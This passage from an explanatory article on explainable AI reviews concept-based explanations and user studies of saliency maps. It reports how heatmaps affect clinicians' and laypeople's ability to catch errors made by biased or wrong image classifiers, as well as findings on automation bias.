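In tests that deleted concepts in order of importance, the exact contributions still did better than gradients or Sobol indices. With the exact decomposition, ImageNet accuracy was less than 3 percent lower than for B-cos networks without the autoencoder. The concepts were also more consistent in content across images than single units, scoring 0.37 rather than 0.09 on a measure based on DINOv2 features. But as with Sum-of-Parts, the explanation applies only to the new classifier.

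Shared concepts help in comparing classes. When FaCT classified a basketball picture as "volleyball", an ordinary map could show which areas mattered but not why the model confused the classes. The decomposition showed that concepts including balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied CRAFT to the same photograph with another network, it found what looked like the same floor in both classes but treated it as two unrelated concepts.

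Concept explanations need more assumptions to provide this extra meaning. The user has to choose a layer and the number of concepts, and assume that directions are the right way to divide the activations. FaCT makes the last assumption true of the classifier by design, but its concepts can still be hard to understand. In an early layer, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every image, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent average activations. Their contributions are exact and large, but they don't correspond to anything a person could point to in a photograph. Some other concepts made little sense to the people who rated them, and the researchers leave open whether a classifier without such concepts could be as accurate.

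A consistent concept still needs a name. The researchers described two of the concepts shared by basketball and volleyball as "person with shirt" and "limbs", but an automatic labelling tool called them "rugby" and "flexible". Someone who saw only the label "rugby" might think the classifier had confused three sports, even though the concept's contribution is exactly right.

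## What people conclude from saliency maps

People use saliency maps to judge either an image or the model that classified it, and a map that helps with one task can be useless for the other. For example, a doctor who sees a heatmap beside a model's diagnosis wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia, while a developer looking at the same heatmap wants to know whether the model relied on the lungs or on a metal marker at the edge of the X-ray.

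### What 68 user studies found

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and sorted them by task. Participants judged the model in 37 of them, the image in 27, and both in four. Müller counted only measures of performance, such as accuracy or speed, because people often like an explanation that does not help them. Faithfulness tests also cannot replace user studies, because their results typically differ from what happens when people work with the maps.

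Of the 68 studies, 47 compared performance with saliency maps to performance with no explanation. Maps improved performance in 26 of these, worsened it in 14 and made no difference in 33. The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit for some images and none for others. They count the studies in which an effect occurred at all and don't measure its size. Müller did not exclude studies for poor methods, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis.

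The results make more sense when sorted by what participants had to work out.

| What participants had to do | Effect of the maps |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model has a bias or a bug | Mostly helpful |
| Learn how a model tells similar leaves apart | Helpful |
| Predict when a model will confuse two similar species of fox | No help |
| Classify photographs of everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
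| Classify medical or sonar images, as experts | Usually no benefit |
| Learn to tell similar categories apart, with maps as feedback | Helpful in a later test without maps |

In 2022, Colin and colleagues ran the experiments with the leaves and the foxes, and another with a biased model. In all three, participants had to predict the model's answer. Maps helped them with the biased model and the leaves but not with the foxes. Müller suggests that the fox maps looked almost identical whether the model was right or wrong. If a model relies on the face for both species, a map that highlights the face can't show which species the model will predict.

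The type of fault matters for the same reason. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog classifiers, maps made people more cautious about models that relied on shortcuts, but not about models with wrong training labels or scrambled weights. With those faults, participants tended to ignore the maps and look only at the predicted labels.

### Why a map may not help with the image

Maps were usually more helpful for judging the model when the model was wrong, but they helped people judge the image only when the model was right. Müller finds this plausible because someone checking a model needs to notice that it used the wrong part of the image, while someone classifying a bird needs to know which part to look at.

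For many images, people already know where to look. Chu and colleagues asked participants to estimate the age of faces, and saliency maps made no difference, even when the researchers distorted the maps. Participants probably knew to look at wrinkles but found it hard to judge an age from them. When people identified unfamiliar dog breeds in photographs altered to fool the model, maps made them less accurate, presumably because they accepted the model's wrong answers more readily.

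Two studies found that maps helped with simple classification, but both compared them with very weak alternatives. In one, participants saw four maps labelled "class 1" to "class 4" and had to pick the right one. The maps were the only difference between the options, so doing better than random guessing was a weak result.

Some researchers also tested fake maps that highlight eye-catching parts of an image without using the model. People who had to predict the model's answer did better with real maps than with no map, and worse with fake ones, so the real maps carried information about the model. When people had to classify the image themselves, real maps were no better than fake ones.

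### Maps compared with examples and concepts

In 25 of the studies, researchers compared ordinary maps with extended versions or with other kinds of explanation, and the ordinary maps did worse in about three quarters of these studies. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues found that people classified images more accurately when they saw similar images from the dataset than when they saw maps. Concept explanations from CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues, were better than maps for detecting biases.

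Maps led to more accurate decisions than examples when the model was wrong but confident, and when it misclassified something familiar. Examples worked better when the model correctly classified something unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues suggest that people assume a model finds the same images easy as they do, and that a map can correct this assumption.

Six studies supplemented a saliency map with information about what the model had detected, such as similar image patches or the strength of each concept. All six found the combination more helpful than the map alone. This does not show that concepts are more helpful than locations, because participants who saw the combination had more information. Müller warns that researchers often design such comparisons to promote a new method.

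The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another comparison, in which 118 people received either counterfactuals or maps from LIME or LRP. Counterfactuals are altered images that show what would have changed the model's answer. The people who received them reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and their ratings don't show whether counterfactuals improved their decisions.

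### A biased model and 457 clinicians

Clinical experiments matter more for safety because a doctor may be the last person who can catch a model's error. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps help clinicians catch these errors. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

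Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model and six with one. The model was reasonably accurate for three of those six, but the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three, for example by making it predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas the model had used. The accuracies come from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

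| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without any model, clinicians' accuracy was 73 percent. The biased model lowered it by about 11 points without heatmaps and 9 with them. The difference was not statistically significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have offset the 11-point drop.

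The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to realise that the bright area was bone, that bone density can indicate age, and that the model was using age in place of signs of pneumonia. Two thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be biased by patients' demographics. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

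### Highlights that speed up agreement

Well-placed highlights can also make doctors accept advice faster. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions gave 220 physicians eight chest X-rays each, with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was correct for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supposedly led to the advice, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

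When the advice was correct, physicians with boxes made the right diagnosis 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for those with the typical X-ray. Wrong advice led both groups to a wrong diagnosis about three times in four. They were right 23.6 and 26.1 percent of the time, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers measured trust by how closely the final diagnosis matched the advice, divided by the time spent considering it. Boxes raised this measure whether the advice was right or wrong, perhaps partly because a box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray. The physicians did not rate advice with boxes as more useful, so they may not have noticed the effect.

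No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether adding boxes to the advice is better or worse than giving the advice alone. Three radiologists drew the boxes by hand, and a real attribution method might place them less sensibly. The result is therefore about highlights in general, and it suggests that even ideal ones do not protect doctors from wrong advice.

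### Maps and text on the same X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used a real classifier and real Grad-CAM maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but did not specialise in it. Each looked at 80 X-rays with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and said whether the finding was present. Twenty suggestions came with no explanation, 20 with a map, 20 with a sentence or two of generated text, and 20 with both. The suggestions were correct 70 percent of the time in every condition.

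Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants still liked text best. They ranked maps lowest on average, below no explanation, and thought the model with maps was 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, although the classifier was the same.

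Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. The effect of an explanation depended on whether this rating fitted the suggestion:

| | Suggestion wrong | Suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation clinically poor | Reveals the error | Causes doubt about a correct answer |
| Explanation clinically good | Makes the error convincing | Supports a correct answer |

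When the two matched, participants given both a map and text were 6.3 points more accurate than those given no explanation and 4.5 points more accurate than those given only a map. When the two did not match, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

A map that is "clinically correct" in this sense is not necessarily faithful, and it can highlight the right part of the lung even when the classifier misread that part. Making maps look more sensible could therefore make wrong advice more dangerous, unless the maps look worse when the model is wrong.

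### Six radiologists and 200 mammograms

The most favourable clinical result comes from a mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 examinations alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly changed 30 percent of the recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to rate suspicion of cancer.

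In half of the altered cases, the recommendation appeared before the radiologist had decided. Radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 percent) without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 (17.8 percent) with them. The tendency to follow a machine without checking is called automation bias. In the other half, the recommendation appeared after a first reading, and radiologists changed a correct judgement to match it in 33.9 percent of cases without heatmaps and 17.2 percent with them.

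These effects are large, but the study design allows other explanations. The reading with heatmaps apparently always came last, so the radiologists had already seen each examination twice and had more practice with the system. The published statistical model also gives a smaller effect for automation bias, equivalent to a fall from 36 to about 24 percent.

The way the study created errors may also have helped. It changed the recommendation but not the model, so the heatmap presumably still showed what had led to the original recommendation, and a radiologist could have noticed the mismatch. When a model makes a genuine error, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may fit the wrong answer perfectly.

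### Why the results differ

Viewers are more likely to catch an error if the location of the highlight reveals it. A highlighted hospital tag is suspicious because no disease could be there. But if the model confuses pneumonia with heart failure, a highlighted lung looks reasonable, because both conditions affect the lungs. This fits earlier research on luggage screening and mammography, which found that correct marks help people find real targets, while wrong marks make people miss them and report false ones.

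AI advice can also have a strong effect without a heatmap. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists found a median of 71 percent of cancers, but only 39 percent when an AI system wrongly suggested there was none. They also spent less time looking at those cancers. The test used 60 mammograms, 14 of which had such a false negative (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). A heatmap shown beside the advice has to overcome this influence, and it may have nothing to highlight when the AI misses a cancer.

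Readers' expertise also matters. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which annotated advice clearly helped internal and emergency medicine physicians but helped radiologists only slightly. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, when the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists more than the typical X-ray did only if the system's reported confidence was high, and helped radiologists more only if it was low. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong recommendations most often and benefited most from heatmaps, but each experience group had only two people.

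Such findings are fragile when there are few readers, even if each person reads many images. In Milan, each radiologist made 30 of the 180 decisions behind each percentage. In the extreme case, one person switching from always following the altered advice to never following it would lower the overall rate by 17 points, almost the whole reported fall. Using 200 mammograms therefore cannot make up for having six readers. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* had only four. According to Müller, their accuracy improved when the maps were shown with the model's predictions and confidence, but not when the maps were shown alone.

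*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a less encouraging result from a larger group of specialists, 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with AI predictions and 88.5 percent with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not significant. If the study had not tested predictions without maps, the maps would have appeared to cause an improvement that came almost entirely from the predictions.

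### "It saw the ear"

A viewer who sees a bright patch over a dog's ear on a saliency map may say the model "saw the ear". That description comes from the viewer, not the map, as with the bowl of ramen in the first section. If the viewer also uses ears to recognise dogs, the explanation feels complete and testing it seems unnecessary.

Several studies in Müller's review show people adding meaning in this way. When a map highlights an area that people find informative, they tend to infer that the model's answer is correct. In one experiment, well-placed maps led participants to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. People also tend to assume that highlighted features are relevant when the model classifies an image correctly and irrelevant when it doesn't, although a model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut.

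Kim and colleagues, who developed TCAV, tested this with images that had captions written on them. Participants had to tell from saliency maps whether a model relied on the picture or the caption. They could not always tell, even though the two cues were in different places, which should suit a saliency map.

Experts can also conclude too much from saliency maps. AI developers told Balayn and colleagues that the maps helped them form ideas about which features a model was using. But some stopped looking for other faults once a few maps seemed to confirm a problem. A few maps can't show whether the problem affects the whole dataset, or whether the developer has identified the right feature.

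A suggested diagnosis can also influence what people think a saliency map shows. For one X-ray in Kayser and colleagues' study, the model wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs. The explanations got high ratings for clinical correctness, and they misled participants into agreeing with the diagnosis. A bright patch over a shadow in the lung is as compatible with pneumonia as with bleeding, but a reader who has just seen the word "haemorrhage" may take it as evidence of blood.
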